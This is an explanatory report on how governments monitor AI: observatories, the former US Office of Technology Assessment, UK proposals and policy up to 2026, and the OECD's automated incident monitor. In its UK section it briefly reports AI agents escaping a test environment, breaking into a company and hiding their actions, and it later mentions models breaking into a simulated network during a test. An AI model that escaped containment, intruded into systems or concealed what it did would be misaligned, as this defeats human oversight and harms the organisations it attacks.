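# Technology observatories and government monitoring of AI

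## What government monitoring of AI is, and the argument for it

Government monitoring of AI means that a state or group of states regularly collects information about what AI systems can do, who builds and uses them, what resources go into them and how they affect people. Governments do the same for prices, road traffic and infectious disease. With AI, they have more often called in experts after a problem appeared. Since 2021 several authors have argued that this is too slow. Some public bodies now track the field continuously, including an AI observatory at the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

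What a monitor can learn depends on its sources. Some monitors read only public material, such as research papers and news reports. Others use information that companies choose to share. A few can use compelled disclosure, which is information that a company must give the state by law.

### Observatories and their neighbours

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a chosen question, such as how well a system performs a given task, and monitoring as repeating a measurement over time. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, adds that the measurements should come in a common format. This matters because two tests with different questions, given in different years, do not show a trend.

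An observatory is a standing body that collects, compares and publishes information about a field, usually without power to regulate it. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, proposed a global one modelled on the UN's climate panel. The observatory would keep a standard database of incidents and a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, pool data on spending and use, and publish an annual report. Governments would decide what to do, though under the proposal the observatory would ideally also set rules for access to models, which is closer to regulation.

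Unlike a regulator, an observatory cannot order a company to change something and can only publish what it finds. A horizon-scanning team looks for issues that may arise in future and estimates when they will. A technology assessment office studies the likely consequences of a particular technology and lays out the options, often because a legislator has asked. An observatory differs from both because it returns to the same questions year after year.

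### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States had a technology assessment office for two decades, until Congress closed it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set its policies, according to OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), counts about 750 OTA assessments, background papers and other products. OTA's appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Its reports set out choices for Congress without recommending one.

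OTA's founders had wanted something closer to a monitor. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who introduced the original bill, hoped to anticipate the harms of new technology, especially to the environment. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes how that goal narrowed. Critics who saw the proposal as disguised regulation spoke of "technology arrestment". Daddario and his allies responded by stressing the safer purpose of giving Congress its own technical advice, so that it would not have to rely on the executive branch. Congress then kept tight control of the office. Kunkle concludes that OTA became more an information agency answering congressional requests than an independent early-warning or monitoring mechanism.

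In 1995 a new Republican majority was cutting the size of government, and OTA was an easy target. The main criticism was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of its budget, argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same job, though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". Critics also said OTA was too slow, because a full study commonly took 18 months to two years and Congress had sometimes already decided by then. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. The worst quarrel was over President Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit. Congressman Rush Holt later answered that the technology plainly would not work as claimed, and that OTA had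 said so.

The charge that OTA duplicated others' work looks weaker in hindsight. The accounting office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office, took up technology assessment, but the Congressional Research Service lists only 16 such reports from 2002 to 2019. OTA's 750 include many shorter papers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Respect for the quality of its work did not save OTA, which got all its money from legislators it sometimes annoyed.

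### Four premises

Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when the 2021 paper appeared. Jack Clark was at Anthropic, an AI company that any monitor of the kind they proposed would have to watch. Their case can be set out as four premises:

1. Governments lack timely, detailed information about AI.
2. The field already produces data that governments could measure.
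3. Continuous tracking allows earlier and better-aimed action than ad hoc panels of experts.
4. Governments must own the core of the work, or they will depend on monitors with commercial interests.

As evidence that governments lack information about AI, Whittlestone and Clark cite cases in which lawmakers responded late: the spread of face recognition by private firms, deepfake video, biased language and vision systems, and opaque recommendation engines on social media. All of these grew out of technologies that had been in development for well over a decade, so governments could have anticipated them but mostly did not look.

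AI researchers post most of their papers openly, so anyone can track which subfields are growing. In 2020, computer vision made up 31.7% of the AI papers on the main preprint server. Researchers also score their systems on shared tests called benchmarks, although the scores are a weak guide to what a system will do in the world. Published papers often contained enough detail for readers to estimate the computing power, or compute, behind a result. These estimates are a useful early sign of capability, because language models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

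The case for continuous tracking is based on an analogy with inflation. Finance ministries have a monthly inflation figure, so they don't need to wait for a crisis and then ask economists whether prices have gone up. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which develops the same comparison, describes this figure as distilling thousands of prices into one estimate. The analogy works well for regular measurement but less well for a single number, because the effects of AI, unlike prices, have no common unit. There is no obvious way to add a wrongful face match to a lost job. AI monitoring can realistically offer a set of separate series, which can still be informative when compared. If uses of AI for attacking computer systems were growing much faster than uses for defending them, a government could put money into defence before the gap hurt anyone.

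Whittlestone and Clark think expert panels are sometimes the best tool when little is known or much has just changed. But they argue that a government that does not monitor AI often cannot tell which panel it needs to convene.

They would let universities or contractors run parts of the monitoring, but want government to choose the objectives and hold the core datasets, search tools and indexes. This is partly so that the results reach the people writing policy, and partly so that officials learn to interpret them. Think tanks and companies may also lose interest and stop collecting data, which would cut the time series short.

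Their worked example is face recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit that found commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The finding started a wide public argument, and at least one vendor updated its product. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, published its own tests of more than a hundred face recognition systems. It found significant demographic disparities and released about 1,200 more pages of technical analysis identifying problems in particular systems.

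The example supports the fourth premise fairly well. NIST could test at a scale that two researchers could not, and Gender Shades had built on a dataset and method that NIST developed earlier. The example gives less support to the third premise, because neither exercise was monitoring. Gender Shades was a single audit, NIST had said only that it might do further studies, and the two tested different tasks, so their results can't be compared to find a trend. Whittlestone and Clark acknowledge that both were periodic audits. They propose running such tests continuously against ready-made datasets, which would also catch systems that change after release. The example doesn't show whether continuous results would have prompted faster action than the two reports did.

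### Can a monitor see in time?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, and that by then it is so entrenched that changing it is expensive and slow. Monitoring is partly an attempt to address this problem by watching research and inputs, which change before products do. It can help governments predict what a technology will be able to do, but not how people will use it. For example, a government could have foreseen cheap face recognition from rising scores in image recognition, but not which police forces would buy the systems or what mistakes would follow.

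Counting harms has the opposite problem, because the count stays low until something goes badly wrong. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful missions led engineers to neglect warnings before the launch that destroyed it.

A further doubt is whether officials would know what to watch. Bronwyn Howell raises it in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Regulators always know less than the firms they oversee, but Howell argues that AI firms are themselves still finding out what their systems can do. Howell borrows the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Paperwork about known risks will not reveal what no one foresaw,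 yet the EU's AI Act uses the word "risk" 767 times by Howell's count and mentions uncertainty only in the legal sense.

This is a serious objection to any promise of early warning, but it matters much less for testing face recognition for bias, where the question is already clear. As a remedy, Howell's essay proposes hiring people who understand both the technology and the industries that use it, and who can make judgements with little data. Such people are scarce, and AI companies also want to hire them.

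### Waiting for evidence

If monitoring produces evidence, a government might reasonably decide to monitor first and legislate later, though whether it should is disputed. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that before governments adopt "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. This concern is reasonable, because a rule based on a wrong guess about the danger can burden everyone without protecting anyone.

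Casper and colleagues reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating can stop governments from getting any. The existing evidence is biased because companies disclose selectively, they fund or employ many of the researchers, and some harms are harder to study than others. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests spent decades asking for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. Process rules might require developers to register a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) or report serious incidents. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, since those rules produce the missing information.

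The distinction is useful, but Casper and colleagues say little about the drawbacks. They call the downside of some extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI, which assumes a view of those risks that the other side does not share. They also report that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. That is a fair criticism, but it has little bearing on whether the article's argument is right. The two camps are closer than the exchange suggests. The 2024 article called for monitoring, a registry and incident reporting, though it did not say what regulators should do about them, and by 2025 Bommasani and others from the group were urging governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. The two sides still disagree about how much other action can wait while governments gather information.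 A monitor could serve either side, because a government that wants to delay can always cite the data it is still collecting.

### A monitor that nobody uses, or that sees too little

Whittlestone and Clark think their plan is most likely to fail if a government funds a "measurement body" that has poor links to the rest of government and produces information that doesn't help with any actual decision. They suggest starting with small pilot projects, each with a clear policy need and a specific official who wants the results. One pilot would examine who is missing from common AI datasets, then fund new data to fill the gaps.

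OTA's history suggests this advice is harder to follow than it sounds. OTA had identified customers and worked to their requests, yet in 1979 a Senate subcommittee chairman relayed complaints that most of its studies gathered dust in a warehouse. Working to requests also kept OTA from becoming an early-warning body. Officials tend to ask about problems they have already noticed, so a monitor that answers only their questions will miss much of what it exists to find. But if it ignores their questions, nobody may read its reports. Pilots are a sensible way to start, but they don't resolve this tension.

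In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say that governments would examine what is commercially available and would not seek more than "a standard customer could expect to get". They do not want the state to obtain companies' secrets, though they allow some exceptions for security, where they expect monitoring to draw on classified data or confidential exchanges with industry. In 2021, governments would have given up little by accepting this limit to make monitoring politically acceptable, since so much was public anyway. They would soon have given up more. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the compute used in training and the makeup of the dataset, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the case to show how commercial priorities decide what outsiders learn. A government with a customer's access could still have tested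 GPT-4's answers, but it could not have tracked what went into the model or examined a system that a company kept for its own use. Casper and colleagues want developers to register frontier systems whether or not they release them, which only a law can reliably enforce.

Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not act. They expected companies to exploit the lack of monitoring by deploying AI whose harms fall on other people, while governments lacked the tools to respond. They expected the gap in knowledge between companies and the state to widen until some deployment caught policymakers off guard and led to hurried, badly informed law. And they expected others to do the monitoring instead, most likely bodies that the private sector would fund and shape around narrow commercial interests. They gave no dates or thresholds,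 so the predictions can't be strictly tested. The last is the easiest to check, because it mostly requires finding out who funds existing monitors.

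## The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 plan for the UK

The Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2023 paper *Keeping an eye on AI* (lead author Elliot Jones) applies the general argument for monitoring to the UK. It examines how the government could gather information about AI's capabilities, trends, risks and opportunities and summarise it quickly enough to guide policy. The culture department supported the research through UKRI, the national research funder, which also supplied the initial hypotheses and requested particular outputs. The findings did not represent the department's views.

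Jones worked from published literature, with contributions from Jenny Brennan, Connor Dunlop and Andrew Strait. They ran keyword searches on Google Scholar and Elicit, a tool that searches academic papers, then followed up references in the results. They did no interviews, so the paper is a better guide to what others had proposed than to what regulators or companies would accept.

Four months earlier the government had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, who would work from shared principles without new legal duties. It also proposed several central functions to support the regulators, and the institute thought three of them could do some of the monitoring: horizon scanning, cross-sector risk assessment, and support for innovators, through which companies would volunteer information about upcoming products. But even the first versions of these functions were not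 due until more than a year after the white paper. The institute thought this was too slow and recommended starting small pilot projects immediately. It did not propose a new body called an observatory, and it used that word only for the OECD's observatory.

### Five things to measure

The Ada Lovelace Institute sorts what a government could measure about AI into five classes. Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads chest X-rays and flags possible cancers. Inputs are what goes into building and running the tool, such as training scans, computing time and energy. Facts about the data and model include who built the tool and where, what it cost and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has. Development processes cover how the developer tested the tool, what it scored, and whether the work involved an ethics committee or an impact assessment.

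Outputs and outcomes are the results once the hospital starts using the tool, such as how many patients it serves, how much revenue it earns and how many errors staff document. Externalities are harms that neither the developer nor the hospital pays for. The tool might infringe patients' privacy or add to carbon emissions, and radiologists who rely on it might lose the skill of reading scans.

No single organisation holds all of this information. The developer knows the inputs and the test results, and the hospital knows how many patients it scanned. Nobody may be recording radiologists' loss of skill, which would show up only over years and in comparison with radiologists who work without the tool. The institute therefore wants regulators who already know the sector to do much of the collecting. For diagnostic tools in England, these are the medicines and devices regulator and the Care Quality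 Commission, which inspects hospitals.

Monitors also need to link separate figures to explain them. A rise in missed cancers, for example, could mean that the tool had got worse or just that more hospitals were using it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that judging AI's effects requires evidence connecting use with impact, so monitors should combine data on where companies build models into products, how people use those products and what incidents follow.

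### Why benchmark scores are not enough

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns against basing policy on benchmark scores alone, although they are the most readily available measure. Most benchmarks test accuracy and similar qualities, such as the share of real cancers that a tool finds. There were no consistent tests for wider social effects, including bias. Companies also don't publish benchmark results consistently.

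Even a published score may mislead. If some of the test scans were also in the training data, whether by accident or design, the tool may do well on the test but badly in another hospital. The score also doesn't show how the developer achieved it, so outsiders can't easily reproduce it. A government that relies on such scores could fund tools that fail in practice. Researchers at AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring project, had similarly found from their own attempts that benchmarks and competitions were behind much of AI's recent progress, but that the results didn't give policymakers a suitable way to judge what systems could do.

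The institute still regards benchmarks as potentially important and wants governments to help design them and to encourage routine publication, with the limitations stated. It would add measures such as how efficiently a system uses data and compute, whether others can replicate its results and how well it performs outside its training data. These would give a fuller picture. Some of the other measures it suggests, such as novelty and explainability, are harder to measure than accuracy, and the institute doesn't explain how to score them.

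### Seven existing monitors

The institute then surveyed seven existing monitors, without claiming that the list was complete. The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth produced two of them, the annual State of AI Report and an index of who owns large clusters of AI chips. The others were Stanford University's AI Index, a dataset of models kept by the research group Epoch, the volunteer-run AI Incident Database, the forecasting site Metaculus, and AI Watch.

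Annual reports date quickly in a fast-moving field, and venture capitalists may see the field from the industry's side. A 2021 analysis of Metaculus found that its forecasters had tended to expect AI developments sooner than they happened. Small organisations and volunteers might also stop their work at any time.

Epoch's dataset was among the most systematic. It covered more than 500 notable or large models going back to 1950 and recorded the compute, data, cost and number of parameters of each in a standard form, so readers could follow trends across decades. Where developers had not published a figure, Epoch's staff estimated it from whatever they could find. This method works less well as companies publish less about their models, and it misses models that they never release.

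AI Watch's survival was not in doubt in the same way, because it belonged to the European Commission's research centre, which produced its reports for policymakers. It covered investment, national strategies, technology and social effects. But it looked mainly at Europe, published its index once a year and did not use live data in its dashboards. Public ownership made the work more secure and more useful to officials, but did not give them access to information held inside companies.

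The survey also partly supports Whittlestone and Clark's prediction that privately funded bodies would take over monitoring if governments held back. Of the seven monitors, only AI Watch was part of a public body. Venture capitalists produced two, and a university, two non-profits and a public benefit corporation ran the other four. Commercial interests were less dominant than Whittlestone and Clark had feared. However, the survey records what kind of organisation ran each monitor, not who paid for it.

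### What only a government can obtain

The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks the main thing a government can add is the power to compel disclosure. Whittlestone and Clark had mostly limited the state to what an ordinary customer could get, but the institute dropped that limit. It argued that companies may trust a government as an intermediary and show it commercially sensitive material, and that the government can pass a law requiring disclosure if they do not.

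The Institute suggested, for instance, that the government require model cards and datasheets, standard documents that describe a model and the data behind it. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could ask customers for these documents before letting them train a model, and could share information on compute use. Much of this could begin voluntarily, with regulators offering companies early advice about the rules and companies telling regulators what they were about to release. If companies did not cooperate, the government could impose a legal duty for systems above some threshold of compute or risk.

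Companies sometimes have a good reason for secrecy, because the details of a powerful model could help a fraudster or a hostile state. The institute accepts this, but thinks a democratic government has the legitimacy to decide which information is dangerous and which it needs. A company has an interest in making that decision in its own favour.

However, developers build many of the most advanced systems abroad, and the institute acknowledges that the government's powers to gather information often stop at the border. It explains why a state might compel disclosure but doesn't specify exactly which new powers the UK would need. A minister would have had to do much more work to turn the argument into a bill.

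### Eight mechanisms for regulators

The institute compares eight existing ways for regulators to get information from the industries they oversee, grouped by whether they apply before or after a system goes into use.

| Mechanism | When it operates | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for model cards and datasheets | Before | Regulators struggle to enforce them on foreign companies |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Before | They cost a lot, and participants may be untypical |
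| Advisory services run by several agencies | Before | They are costly, and the agencies may not share what they learn |
| Inspection and audit | After | Auditors lack agreed methods and can't reach most systems |
| Whistleblower protection | After | Staff may stay silent, and some reports are false |
| Whistleblower rewards | After | Payment is slow, and staff may gain by waiting |
| Incident reporting | After | Companies under-report, and rule changes break the trend |
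| Ombudsman | After | It may lack powers and struggle to examine automated decisions |

A sandbox lets a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with a temporary exemption from the rules. Britain's financial regulator has one. The regulator sees the product before the public does, and the company gets early guidance. But designing a sandbox alone usually takes at least six months, even in rich countries, and almost two thirds of the regulators in one set of interviews said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed. Testing one product in controlled conditions also reveals little about what happens when a whole market adopts it. The EU's plans for AI sandboxes favoured start-ups and so would have missed the larger companies. A regulator keen to attract participants may also relax its safeguards too far.

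Audits have the advantage of examining systems in real use. In a survey of algorithm auditors, almost all said their biggest obstacles were companies refusing audits and the lack of any power to enforce the results. Non-disclosure agreements also stopped many from publishing their findings. A regulator with statutory powers could overcome these obstacles, but it could audit only a fraction of the AI systems in use and would have to develop some of its own methods. The institute sensibly recommends concentrating on high-risk or poorly understood systems, though a regulator would first need another source of information to identify them.

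Whistleblower rewards could reveal things that a company would hide from an auditor. Britain had used them sparingly. Its competition authority offered up to £100,000 for reports of illegal cartels, while American law lets people who expose safety faults in cars collect up to 30% of the resulting penalties. But someone who earns a share of the fine may do better by waiting for the wrongdoing, and with it the fine, to grow. Investigations take years, so the money may come too late to help someone who has lost their job. In 2014 British financial regulators said they had found no empirical evidence that such incentives increased the number or quality of reports. With AI, there may also be no fine to share where no law covers the conduct. The institute mentions flat payments that don't depend on a prosecution, which would suit AI better.

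Incident reporting already works in data protection, where companies must tell the authorities about certain breaches within 72 hours. An ombudsman, who takes complaints from the public, can find problems that companies don't report. Sweden's equality ombudsman investigated how a state-owned bank's algorithm scored the credit risk of people over 60, and the bank changed its rules. But larger schemes are expensive. Britain's financial services ombudsman had a budget of around £250 million.

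### Why foundation models need a central body

These mechanisms suit a system in which each regulator monitors its own industry. Foundation models fit that system badly because one model can be used in many industries. By the time the institute published its plan, companies were already using GPT-4 in a search engine, a language course, a tutoring service and an aid for blind people. A fault in the model may appear in all four products, and a regulator that sees only one would probably blame that product rather than the model.

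Separate regulators might also send the same developer overlapping or contradictory demands. The institute therefore suggests a central body that deals directly with the developers of foundation models. Regulators would pass it their concerns about particular products, and it would look for faults that recur across sectors. It would then question the developer and share the answers across government.

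### The three pilots

The institute recommended three pilots. One was a national public repository of harms and failures from AI, including possible risks from systems still in development. The AI Incident Database relies on published reports, but this repository would also include incidents that regulators know about and the public may not. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 96% agreed that leading AI companies should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. The proposal doesn't specify who would have to report or whether they could do so anonymously. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats both questions, and what happens after a report arrives, as basic design choices. It draws lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries.

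Another pilot would produce regular statistics on compute. Officials would combine financial reports, import duties and export controls with information that companies volunteer, and could add Epoch's data. Compute is easier to track than talent or data, and a large concentration of it suggests that someone may be training a powerful model. The institute warns that compute will become a poorer proxy for capability if developers learn to do more with less of it, change how they design models or turn to specialised ones. A government that watched only the biggest computing projects could then miss a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute.

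The remaining pilot was for companies to tell the government when they planned a large training run. Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone interviewed policy researchers, officials and staff at AI companies for *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), which contains the fullest design. Companies would voluntarily send a "training run report" on any new foundation model above some level of compute or general ability. The report would list the amount of compute and the number, type, location and suppliers of the chips. It would also describe the model's intended uses and the results of every evaluation, including tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Reporting test results alongside compute partly addresses the concern about using compute as a proxy.

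Companies would update the report, with versions before, during and after training. Ideally, the government would get at least a month's notice before training began and another month's notice before release. The scheme would need only a policy manager and two technical experts in the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government unit.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised the government early or priority access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone explain why this access was no substitute for reports from the companies. Officials could not run all the evaluations that companies could, and they could not learn some facts, such as how much compute went into a model, by using it. Access also comes late, once there is a model to test. Mulani and Whittlestone acknowledge that the reports might leak to competitors or criminals, and that companies might avoid running tests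 whose results they would have to share. Their remedies include tight security and perhaps some protection from legal liability. Such protection might encourage companies to share information, but it would also make it harder for the government to act on that information.

### What the UK had done by December 2026

In late 2023, *Artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a think tank, found it unclear whether the monitoring planned under the white paper's central functions would produce a unit with enough skill and authority to coordinate regulators. By then, four regulators were piloting a joint advice service for innovators. That autumn the government also created what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is not a regulator. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights still listed a fragmented regulatory landscape among the problems with existing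 protections in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called for a new oversight body covering the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. That body would go beyond the coordinating role that the Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested three years earlier.

The proposal for incident reporting progressed furthest, though late and in a different form. Rough (2026) recounts in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents like this from researchers, companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. In October the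 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how organisations might report near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals and water. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. But in November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails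 for growth* (2026) still listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British AI safety, along with weak protection for whistleblowers. A security regime for essential services would also differ from the public repository proposed in 2023, which would have covered biased hiring tools as well as hacked hospitals.

Narayan's October measures included neither regular compute statistics nor notice of training runs. The closest measure to the statistics was a promise to explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about how companies develop and run AI. Instead of notice of training runs, the government had access to some models before release, through AISI. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents.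 Mulani and Whittlestone thought early access insufficient and wanted reports alongside it, which the October plans did not add.

Ministers took different public positions on AI legislation. Rough notes that Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 pledges but had not introduced them by October 2026. That month Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. His reason, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, was that Britain might lose access to the models. Officials similarly feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were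 created.

The fear is plausible, since Britain depends on companies that could release their models elsewhere first. That dependence also gives those companies a say in how closely the state may examine them. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That would give the government power over products on the British market, but much less over a model that a company trains abroad and keeps for its own use.

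## Observatories that work from public information

An observatory that uses only public information needs no legal powers, so it can cover companies in any country. The main intergovernmental example is the OECD.AI Policy Observatory. The OECD launched it in 2020, a year after its members adopted principles for trustworthy AI, to help governments put those principles into practice. It has close ties to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that carries out research on AI policy. In 2024, the partnership had 28 member countries plus the EU, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). It merged with the OECD's own work on AI that year.

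The observatory's best-known resource is a database of national AI strategies, laws and programmes. Officials in each country supply most of the entries, so the database records what governments have announced better than what they have done. In 2025 the OECD added capability indicators, which rate AI from level 1 to level 5 on nine human abilities, such as language, vision and social interaction. The indicators are easier for a minister to interpret than a benchmark score. But experts set the levels by judgement, and they would have to revise them often because AI is advancing so quickly.

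The observatory also publishes reports that companies write about themselves. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code after the summit that began the work. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on how their practices compare with the code. The OECD calls this reporting system the first international voluntary tool of its kind. Its early analysis was based on submissions from 20 organisations. Anyone can read the reports, but the information in them is volunteered, because companies decide whether to take part and how to describe what they do.

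### How AIM turns news into incidents

The observatory tracks harms through the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which began in 2023. At the launch, the OECD called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg" and expected AIM to become a worldwide pool of standardised reports. In December 2026, AIM still relied on news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions as future additions.

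The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
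- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A driverless car hitting a cyclist is an incident, while a fault in the car that engineers find before anyone gets hurt is a hazard. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* leaves each government to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

AIM applies these definitions automatically, in five steps:

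1. Event Registry, a commercial news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
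3. The same two models label each article from its text. If the articles disagree with the event's label, their most common label replaces it.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It uses three articles from different, highly ranked outlets.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries whose summaries most resemble the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it.

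In the OECD's example of the third step, the models first label an event an incident, but then label two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. This is a reasonable check, because an article contains more information than a summary. But the vote gives each article equal weight, regardless of how good its evidence is. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice injures someone. If one newspaper documents the injury and two others discuss only the general danger of such advice, AIM could record a hazard even though the harm has already happened.

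AIM adds new articles to an event for four days. This captures the peak of coverage, but a lawsuit or an official investigation usually comes much later. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to enter AIM as separate events.

The OECD's description of this method was the same in December 2026 as in a September 2025 copy, but the monitor seems to have changed. AIM prints a short explanation of each label, and by late 2026 many of these explanations listed two further categories as considered and rejected, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", neither of which is in the published method. The classifier may therefore have new instructions. If so, an outsider cannot tell when it got them or how they affected the counts. The description also gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

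### What the counts mean

The totals on the website fit the higher figure. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 18,935 entries when the newest was dated 10 November 2026, and about 19,660 when the newest was dated 5 December. That is an increase of about 725 in 25 days, or 29 a day.

Many of the 29 entries a day are hazards, not cases in which AI harmed people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. Even a count of incidents alone could rise for several reasons. AI systems might be doing more harm, either because they had become more dangerous or because more people were using them. Journalists might be writing more about AI, including scams that nobody would have reported in 2022. Or the OECD might have changed the classifier, which could raise the count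 overnight without any increase in harm. The OECD has also been relabelling entries from before November 2024 with its newer method, so the total can change without any new events.

One way to allow for the growth in coverage is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI news. In a January 2026 conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable. According to the monitor's website, the share has fallen. Both claims are much less alarming than the "exponential increase" in the OECD's *AI Incidents*, an overview of the project, but they don't contradict it, because incidents can multiply without their share rising if AI news also grows quickly.

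The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) also works with proportions. It sorts the reports in AIM into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some themes take a growing share of the coverage, some take a shrinking share, and others come and go. These shares help show where attention is moving, but a theme's share can shrink while the number of reports about it grows, if other themes grow faster.

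The share of AI news that covers incidents has a similar weakness as a measure of danger. The total includes product launches and stories about stock prices, so a busy month for launches would lower the share without making anyone safer. The amount people use AI would be a better denominator, but it can't be determined from news articles.

A more basic problem is how loosely the classifier applies the definitions. In November 2026 the head of Germany's employment agency predicted that AI might eliminate 800,000 jobs in the country over 15 years, while other sectors created new ones. AIM recorded the forecast as a hazard. It also recorded a hazard when Microsoft lobbied against a proposed American ban on Chinese optical parts for data centres, because a foreign state might misuse the parts. Each label can be defended, since "could plausibly lead to" harm covers a great deal. But counting a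 forecast or a lobbying campaign the same way as a dangerous fault in a car makes the total a poor measure of danger.

AIM also applies the distinction between incidents and hazards unevenly. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a fraudster who had used AI-generated photographs. AIM labelled the case an incident, although the man lost nothing and AIM itself described the harm as "narrowly averted". Under the OECD's definitions, the case looks more like a hazard.

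AIM's merging sometimes leaves one event listed twice and sometimes combines unrelated events. On 4 December it listed two hazards for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors' fears about AI and encryption had set off. The OECD's listing for 1 December shows that AIM combined a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and an unrelated, real attack on the Canadian government into one incident. The attack also had its own entry, so the listing counted it twice. The listing also treated the laboratory test as a harm.

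These examples don't give an error rate. The OECD is open about the risk. It calls AIM a beta version, doesn't independently verify the news reports, and asks readers not to treat the contents as its official view.

### The human-edited alternative

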